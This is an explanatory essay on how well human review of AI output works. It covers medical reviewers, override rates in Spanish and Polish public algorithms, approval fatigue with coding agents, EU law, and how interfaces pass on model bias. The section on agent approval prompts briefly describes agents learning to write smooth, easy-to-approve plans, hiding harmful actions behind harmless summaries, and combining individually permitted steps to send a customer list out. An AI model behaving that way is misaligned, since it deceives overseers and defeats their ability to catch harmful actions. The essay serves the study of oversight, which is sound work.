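The last two checks both involve a person looking at this patient's scan, but agreement with the AI is much stronger evidence that the answer is right when the person checks independently. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 80% of cases and the person on 70%. Working separately, they agree on 62% of cases and are both right on 56%, so an answer they agree on is right about 90% of the time. If the person instead sees the AI's answer first and always accepts it, an agreed answer is right only 80% of the time. Most reviewers who see the answer first probably fall somewhere in between.

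In practice an independent match is also worth less than 90%, because a blurred scan is hard for both the reviewer and the AI. Radiologists don't seem to allow for this. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent, and also gave the predictions too little weight. Showing them AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI may lack did. A notice could therefore usefully state whether the reviewer had the patient's history or only the image.

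Checks on single cases and checks on the whole system also catch different problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person can stop or change one output, from systemic oversight, in which developers track the system's results over many cases and retrain it if necessary. A radiologist can correct an error in one report but is unlikely to notice that the AI has slowly got worse for older patients. A developer may see that trend in the monthly figures, but too late to help the patient whose report was wrong today.

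### When each person leaves the check to the other

A vague notice can also weaken the check itself. The patient's doctor sees "reviewed by a human" and assumes a radiologist compared the summary with the scan. The radiologist, who has 60 summaries to approve, reads this one only for obvious nonsense and assumes the doctor will compare it with the scan before treating the patient. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring software, calls this diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share.

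Two people can miss more errors than one if each relaxes because of the other. If the doctor and the radiologist would each catch 80% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they would miss only 4%. If each relaxes and catches 50%, together they would miss 25%, more than the 20% either would miss by working carefully alone. These rates are invented, but Skitka's simulator crews of two made as many errors as people flying alone.

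The reviewer, like the reader, needs to know exactly what check the notice describes. An interface could show the radiologist, beside the approve button, the exact sentence that the doctor will see: "A radiologist compared this summary with the scan." She would then have to make that comparison or choose a weaker sentence. Testers could plant errors in the summaries and see whether radiologists catch more of them with this design than with a plain approve button. Reminders have a poor record, so nobody should assume the design works.

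### The same wrong mark from an AI and from a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether reviewers correct a mistake less often when they think a machine made it. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed one student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The proposed mark was either too harsh (four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8) or too lenient (one was correct, so the fair mark was 2). The researchers randomly labelled it as coming from a colleague or from an AI.

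Teachers then gave their own mark. Its distance from the fair mark is what the paper calls the grading fairness gap.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, with a plausible range of about 0.10 to 0.50 points. This estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

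The trial with physicians in Pakistan lacked this comparison, which shows some automation bias in the strict sense because only the label varied. But the label mattered in only one direction, and it had not mattered in the chest X-ray experiment, so it would be wrong to conclude that experts generally defer to machines.

For anyone writing a notice, the errors that teachers left in place under both labels matter more. A teacher who accepted the harsh 5 would have had a gap of three points. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it still had an average gap of 1.39, so they removed only a little over half of an error they could have found by counting ticks. Some may have disagreed that four right answers out of five deserve exactly 8, and some may not have tried hard, since there was only one invented exercise and 50 cents for charity at stake. Even so, a parent who reads "a teacher has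 checked this mark" would expect the teacher to have corrected more of the error.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even when the mark was harsh.

### How often officials depart from an algorithm

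Public agencies often answer worries about automation by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Auditors have tried to test this by counting how often officials depart from the algorithm's result.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to inform decisions about parole and temporary release. Staff interview each inmate and enter risk factors, a statistical formula produces a risk level, and about 100 validators decide whether to accept it. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matches the algorithm's in 95% of cases "if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

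VioGén helps Spanish police estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will face more violence. The risk level affects what protection she gets. A 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same percentage, but the auditors had limited data, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). The figure also predates VioGén 2, which has been in use since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025).

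The lowest rate of departure from a computer's advice comes from Poland. Until 2019, the country used a questionnaire and a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks changed the computer's choice in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

These low rates suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer would overrule it in exactly those cases, a rate of 5%. A reviewer who overruled 50 cases at random would have the same rate but would catch only two or three of the errors and change about 47 right answers to wrong ones.

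Each system's rules also affect how many overrides are recorded. VioGén officers could raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, so an officer who thought a score was too high had no way to show it. RisCanvi's staff enter the risk factors themselves, and someone who disagrees with a result might change an answer instead of overruling the formula, which would influence the result without counting as an override.

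It is also unclear how often a good reviewer should have overruled RisCanvi. In official figures from 2014, it had rated 77% of the inmates who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, but more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. False alarms were common, as with the hospital alerts, because few inmates reoffended. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza reports that the tool is about as accurate as human experts, so a validator may know that most of the high-risk ratings are wrong without being able to tell which.

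Deaths among women with low risk scores raise the same difficulty. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that a judicial review examined 98 killings and that VioGén had scored 55 of the victims as negligible or low risk. These errors count against the officers' review only if the files held evidence that an attentive officer would have acted on.

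Several kinds of evidence would show whether review is real.

- A second official assesses a random sample of cases without seeing the algorithm's result. If she would raise the risk level in 15% of cases and her colleagues raise it in 5%, the score is probably holding them back. Later outcomes can show whose judgement was better.
- The system's log shows how often reviewers decide too quickly to have read the file.
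- Auditors compare busy days with quiet ones. If officials depart from the algorithm less when they are busy, although the cases are no easier, some of their agreement comes from lack of time.
- Testers plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

There is some evidence of the third kind for VioGén. According to an excerpt from an audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the risk level in 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked. The auditors acknowledge that their sample did not represent victims and lawyers generally. If officers do raise the level less often when they feel overworked, that is more worrying than the 5% figure, because women are in no less danger when the police are busy.

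### Warning reviewers about errors and responsibility

If some reviewers don't look closely, the easiest remedy is to tell them to. In *Check the box!*, 93 people, mostly students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had to pick the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated everyone's suitability. The researchers had built in three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise.

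All participants read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check the ratings. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Right choices out of 5, first job | Right choices out of 5, second job |
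|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning about errors made people look further, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. On the second job, checking increased most clearly on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but people could find the planted errors only on other pages. The warned group also rated their own decisions higher than the group with basic instructions did (4.26 versus 3.72 out of 5). A warning that raises confidence without improving decisions could do harm if it leads a reviewer to sign more readily.

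The notice of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but it did not significantly affect how much they checked or how well they chose. Researchers had also failed to improve pilots' performance by making them accountable.

The experiment can't rule out a benefit, because every group averaged more than four right choices out of five, which left little room for improvement, and each group had only about 30 people. People who checked more tended to choose better, though they may have been more careful in general. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* gives some further support for warnings. In that study, 93% of participants who had read a warning reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. A product team could reasonably include a warning if it points to where errors occur, but should not count the warning as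 a check.

### Approval prompts in AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Many agents ask for the user's permission before some of these steps, so the user reviews proposed actions dozens of times a day. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. As with the officials, most of those approvals may have been right.

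People who are prompted often learn to approve without looking. If one action in 200 is harmful, someone who approves everything is right 199 times out of 200. Each click lets the work continue, and any harm may appear days later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this approval fatigue as a core weakness. It also describes work at Google DeepMind on how attackers might wear users down with prompts or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

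*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies showing that, even before agents existed, few people read or understood the permissions that phone apps asked for, and that people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. With agents, the prompt may also leave out what the user needs to know. Suppose an agent asks to open a customer list and, an hour later, asks to email a file to a supplier. Each request looks fine alone, and the user would have to connect them to see that the agent is about to send the customer list to the supplier.

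According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users let the agent proceed without approval prompts more often, but also interrupt it more often. They may have found that watching the work and stepping in is a better use of attention than approving each step. Supervising this way works only for actions that someone can stop or undo in time.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the attention and skill needed to supervise them. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve without careful checking. They propose changes to both the interface and the working day.

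- Ask less often. The user sets limits within which the agent may act alone, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the agent presents a finished piece of work as one batch showing everything it changed.
- Make important approvals slower. Before a serious step, the interface might ask "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or have users record their own view first.
- Measure the reviewing. Warning signs include review times that fall while approvals stay constant, fewer disagreements as work gets more complex, and users who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. Planted errors test attention directly, and a missed one can trigger a break.
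- Change the job. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate staff, drop targets that reward volume, and give the review to someone who does not benefit from approval.

Asking less often seems the most promising option, because it addresses the cause of the fatigue. A programmer who answers 40 prompts an hour might study four batches properly instead, and she could notice a link between two actions that she would miss if they came an hour apart. But she sees a batch only after the agent has done the work, so batching suits actions she can reverse, such as edits to a document. Deleting a database or sending an email needs its own prompt beforehand.

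The slower approvals are a form of cognitive forcing, which has a mixed record, and a question that appears at every serious step may itself become boilerplate. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that a measure loses value once people aim for it. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals count against her can leave the window open without reading it, though a check based on planted errors is harder to game.

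Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about earlier automation but did not test their proposals on agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts on the user's authority. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how fast people will adapt, and the behaviour of experienced users suggests that some already have.

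### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article does not set a share of errors that they must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera, it generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though both may already have seen the system's match.

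These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person at the end of the process, whether or not that person changes anything. Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, which inform a decision without dictating it.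 An inmate would also find it hard to appeal against the score, because judges treat the decision as the prison administration's.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the lending decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. Records of how often a clerk departs from the computer's result could therefore become legal evidence. A clerk who changes one result in 100 may be drawing strongly on the computer. However, the court was ruling on credit scores and did not set a threshold.

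The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which the FDA applies in its guidance, clinical decision support software can stay outside device regulation only if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. This condition requires only that doctors be able to check the advice, so it doesn't assure a patient that her doctor has done so.

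### Whether oversight rules protect people

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies give governments a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm. An agency can justify a tool it could not otherwise defend by promising that an official will make the final decision.

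Agencies have a motive to make that promise whether or not the official changes any decisions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the AI Act's oversight duty is ineffective in practice.

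Doctors themselves have raised the point about blame. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her choice, and she may be liable if the AI was right. The paper argues that making clinicians responsible for catching errors shifts the burden of AI safety from developers to doctors.

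The case for keeping the rules begins with the limits of testing. Gaube and colleagues regard oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. An official who catches only a third of the errors still reduces the number of people harmed, provided she introduces fewer errors than she catches. An applicant can also tell her that the file describes another person with the same name. Without the rules, some agencies would probably keep the same algorithms and remove the official.

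Supporters of the rules usually compare a flawed algorithm under weak review with the same algorithm under no review, which makes review look worthwhile. Green compares a government that uses the algorithm under weak review with one that never adopted it. Which comparison is right depends on how often tools are approved because review is promised, and there is little evidence on that.

Green's proposal allows human review. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve the case. The agency could get that evidence by planting errors during a pilot. If officials caught 30% of them, the agency could assume the same rate when deciding whether the tool was safe enough to use, and report that rate in the notice.

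## Finding where the interface passes on the model's bias

Officials who catch 30% of planted errors on average may catch fewer of the errors that harm one group than of those that harm another. This matters when the model is biased, meaning its errors consistently lean one way, as when a hiring model underrates women. How much that bias affects applicants depends partly on how the interface presents the model's advice.

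Suppose a hiring model recommends interviews for 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, a gap of 20 points. Recruiters working alone would interview 50% of the men and 45% of the women, a gap of 5 points. If they adopt the model's answer at rate r and otherwise use their own:

final gap = r × model's gap + (1 − r) × users' own gap

The final gap is 17 points when r is 0.8 and 11 points when r is 0.4. A designer can therefore reduce the effect of the model's bias by lowering r, without changing the model, but recruiters will also follow less of its good advice.

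The formula gives a weighted average, so the final gap can't exceed the larger of the two gaps. Recruiters who go from 5 points to 11 have only absorbed part of the model's bias, though researchers often call any increase over the users' own gap "amplification". A final gap above the model's 20 points must have another cause, either uneven adoption or a feedback loop.

Adoption is uneven if, for example, recruiters adopt 80% of the recommendations that favour a man or count against a woman, but only 40% of those that favour a woman or count against a man. If their own judgements are otherwise unrelated to the model's, they will interview about 66% of the men and 32% of the women. That is a gap of 34 points, although neither the model nor the recruiters alone had a gap above 20 points.

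*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions, then did the same for new faces with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Participants stereotyped more when the recommendations matched gender stereotypes. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed this bias, but had less influence. They were more persuasive when participants read a description of the person written by GPT-3.5 than when they saw only the recommended traits.

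A photograph gives little evidence of character, so people may resist biased advice better when they have a CV to read. But the pattern fits selective adherence, where people follow advice that matches their beliefs or stereotypes and ignore it otherwise. The Greek teachers also adopted advice unevenly. The AI label made them correct harsh marks less, but it did not reduce their corrections of lenient marks.

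### Instructions and descriptions

The wording of a model's advice can change how much the model's bias affects people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. Participants had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought he might turn violent.

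Some participants had no AI, and others saw advice from a language model. In some groups, the researchers had trained the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice took the form of either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table shows the odds of calling the police for African-American men relative to white men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means no difference.

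| Advice | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Others: African-American | Others: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the values for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1. Clinical training did not clearly protect against the bias. A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that the description reduced the bias against Muslim men, but the corresponding drop for African-American men could be due to chance.

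The description seems to have worked by making people follow the model less. When the biased model's advice was to call the police, the odds that participants would do so were 2.8 times as high among clinicians and 3.8 times as high among the others. When the model only flagged a risk, the odds hardly changed. But descriptions also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Its odds ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.6 among clinicians and from 2.9 to a statistically insignificant 1.2 among the others. If that model's advice had been good, descriptions would have removed most of its benefit.

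The two versions differed in more than wording. The descriptive version flagged risky calls and showed nothing for the rest, whereas the other version explicitly recommended medical help. The summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have put participants on their guard, so Adam and colleagues accept that they may have had biases that the experiment did not trigger.

Later experiments have confirmed that biased advice changes decisions, but this doesn't confirm the effect of the wording. Vicente and Matute, whose experiments built on Adam's work, did not compare instructions with descriptions. A product team that plans to rely on descriptive wording should repeat the comparison with its own users. It should also check what the system describes because, as *Owning Decisions* argues, descriptive information isn't free of values either. For example, a screen that flags only the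 risk of violence leaves out the risk that the police pose to a man in crisis.

### Heatmaps on a biased model

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model, so it might reveal when the model relies on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested this by asking 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

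Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with heatmaps lowered it by 9.1. That 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the heatmaps gave no reliable protection against the bias.

A heatmap shows which regions of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not how they influenced it. To detect a bias against older patients, a clinician would have to notice the same odd pattern across many of them, but she sees one image at a time. Heatmaps may also add little when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the influential regions raised it to 88.5%, which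 was not a significant further gain.

### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

A biased model may continue to influence people's decisions after it is removed. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) taught volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. In one version, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but always gave the wrong answer when 40% of the cells were dark. People working without its advice rarely misjudged those samples.

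In the second experiment, with 199 people, those with the AI got 35% of these samples wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the other group. People who had used the AI also tended to extend its mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. They classified an average of 2.9 out of five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for the other group.

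In the third experiment, with 197 people, practising alone first did not help. The error rate on the critical samples for people who practised alone first rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was turned on. For people who started with the AI, it went from 37% to 33% when the AI was turned off, a drop that could be due to chance. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that a system errs is not enough to stop people from learning its errors.

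Vicente and Matute describe the AI's influence as long-term, but they measured it immediately after the AI was switched off. People may have kept making errors because they needed time to start looking closely again, or because they had learned a wrong rule from the AI. Testing the same people a week later would show whether the errors last. Either way, a hospital that withdraws a biased system should check its staff's unaided decisions afterwards.

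### When people's decisions train the model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" for 53% of all groups. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it for 65%.

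The network amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the images barely predict which label a person will choose, a network can improve its predictions by picking the more common label. The researchers checked this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then labeled every group "more sad". When they trained it on accurate labels with the same three-point bias, its bias stayed at three points.

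Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces, answering each time before they saw the network's answer. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, 49.9% of their judgments were "more sad". By the last block, 61.4% of their first answers were. This was most of the way to the network's 65% but not beyond it, so training the network had amplified the bias, and people then carried it into their own answers.

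This complicates the hiring formula, because the users' own gap can grow as they work with the model. If the recruiters' gap drifted from 5 points to 12, an adoption rate of 0.4 would give a final gap of about 15 points instead of 11. An interface that makes people answer first would not prevent this, since the participants in this experiment also answered first.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased. They changed their own answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who saw the network's answers. But people who were told that human answers came from an AI changed their own in 32% of disagreements. The label had a large effect here, unlike in the chest X-ray experiment. Participants could not look at the faces again, and may reasonably have expected a machine to judge them better after a half-second glimpse.

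In one of two other tasks Glickman and Sharot tested, people estimated what share of moving dots moved to the right. Within 30 trials, an algorithm that overstated the share by 25 points raised people's estimates by about two points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equally large effects from both.

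In the other task, people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose a white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

None of these experiments tested how long the effects last, and the researchers did not train a second network on the newly biased answers. Whether the bias would keep growing with retraining depends on adoption as well as training. Suppose a company retrains its hiring model on recruiters' final decisions, training enlarges the gap by half, and the recruiters' own gap stays at 5 points. With adoption at 0.8, a final gap of 17 points produces a model gap of 25.5 and then a final gap of about 21, which keeps growing each round. With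 adoption at 0.4, the final gap falls from 11 points to about 10 and keeps shrinking. An interface that lowers adoption could stop this growth, but a company could also avoid it by training on outcomes that recruiters did not decide.

### Suggestions that shift opinions

Writing assistants can pass on a bias even when a question has no right answer. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that argued for one side. The assistant changed the opinions they expressed in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and in a survey afterwards.

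*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this to other topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

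*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how a model's bias can influence people who feel in control. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered. A writer who has three reasons to oppose the death penalty and one to support it may see only the supporting reason on screen, agree with it and build her paragraph around it. The paper does not claim to show cause and effect. If the explanation is right, a log of accepted and rejected suggestions would not reveal the problem, because every acceptance would look like a free choice. An auditor would also have to examine which views the assistant never suggested.

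In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who read an AI summary of a debated issue reported attitudes closer to the summary's stance than people who saw no summary. Summaries shifted attitudes more at the top of the search results than in the middle, but placement made no such difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

### Whether warnings help

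Vicente and Matute also tested warnings with their tissue samples. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, they told some people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was always wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions.

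| Experiment | Information | Wrong with the AI on | Wrong after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People who received a warning made fewer errors in all three experiments, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the time they used the AI. In the third, people with and without the warning did not differ significantly while using the AI or afterward. The paper concludes that the warning reduced inherited bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. That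 doesn't establish that the warned group did better than the unwarned one.

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about a writing assistant's bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes. One possible reason is that a warned person can compare the dark and light cells again and find the error, whereas someone writing about the death penalty has nothing to check a suggestion against. An assistant that offered arguments from several sides might do more than a warning, but it would need the same kind of test.

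### Comparing overrides by group

An audit that examines only the model's outputs can miss bias that arises when people use them. If the hiring model recommended interviews for 50% of men and 50% of women, it would pass such an audit. But if recruiters followed its advice as unevenly as in the earlier example, they would interview about 60% of the men and 38% of the women. This 22-point gap would come entirely from the recruiters' own views and their selective use of the advice.

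Auditors should therefore also count how often users override the advice for each group, with separate counts for favourable and unfavourable advice. The table shows this breakdown for the original hiring model, which recommended 60% of men and 40% of women.

| Model's advice | Overridden for men | Overridden for women |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 10% | 33% |
| Reject | 30% | 9% |
| All advice | 18% | 19% |

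Recruiters override the model's rejections more than three times as often for men as for women. An auditor would miss this by checking only the bottom row, which looks fair, or the overall adoption rate, which is 64% for both groups.

Different override rates don't prove that users are biased, because good recruiters should override the model more often for women if it makes more mistakes about them. To test for bias, auditors can use Adam's method and give recruiters files and advice that are identical except for the applicant's name. Any consistent difference in overrides must come from how recruiters respond to the name. As with planted errors, auditors will need to pool results from many recruiters, especially for small minorities.

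## Handling advice that contradicts what users believe

A recruiter who overrides a model because of the name on a file is acting on a belief about a group. People also resist advice, sometimes rightly, when it contradicts what they believe about the case in front of them. The crew of the US warship Vincennes were wrong to do so in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. An interface that made crews always defer to the system might have saved the plane, but it could cause other disasters when the system is wrong.

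### How often people resist

*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports an experiment on mental health triage in which professionals and psychology students were more willing to trust and accept a mock AI's recommendation when it matched their own first diagnosis. Participants who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own view. Bashkirova and Krpan attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But accepting a contrary recommendation means giving up one's own diagnosis, so even an unbiased clinician would accept matching recommendations more often. The pattern alone therefore doesn't prove bias.

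Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, people were more likely to follow advice that predicted low performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or a person gave the advice. The third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence.

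The researchers suggest that the civil servants were wary because a scandal had broken shortly before. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and the second result may not hold for officials.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 27 master's students switched to an AI's answer when it contradicted their own. The students earned money for each visual puzzle they solved. They answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the answer of an AI that the screen described as about 76% accurate. The AI's answer differed from theirs in 206 cases. In those cases, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% of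 the time when it was highest.

The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and 27 people is a small group, but the drop is large. It also reduced the students' accuracy less than one might expect. The paper's percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52%. Students who gave way every time would have got those 108 right, and the students in the study got about 103 right. An AI is usually less accurate on the cases where people disagree with it, because they agree with it on many of the easy ones. Users deciding whether to give way therefore need to know how often the AI is right when they disagree with it, and the advertised 76% was a poor guide to that.

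### When dismissing advice is rational

Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a mole is harmless. She has a new AI adviser and thinks it equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss. A good adviser would agree with her if both were right or both were wrong:

chance that a good adviser agrees = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

A coin toss would agree 50% of the time. She can use these rates to update her opinion of the adviser once she has seen its answer:

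chance that it is good, if it agrees = 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.50) ≈ 62%

chance that it is good, if it disagrees = 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 26%

The doctor trusts advice more when it matches her view, as the triage clinicians did, but this is not a reasoning error. She has good evidence about the mole, so an adviser that contradicts it is probably a worse one. Her confidence that the mole is harmless should fall too, but only from 90% to 79%.

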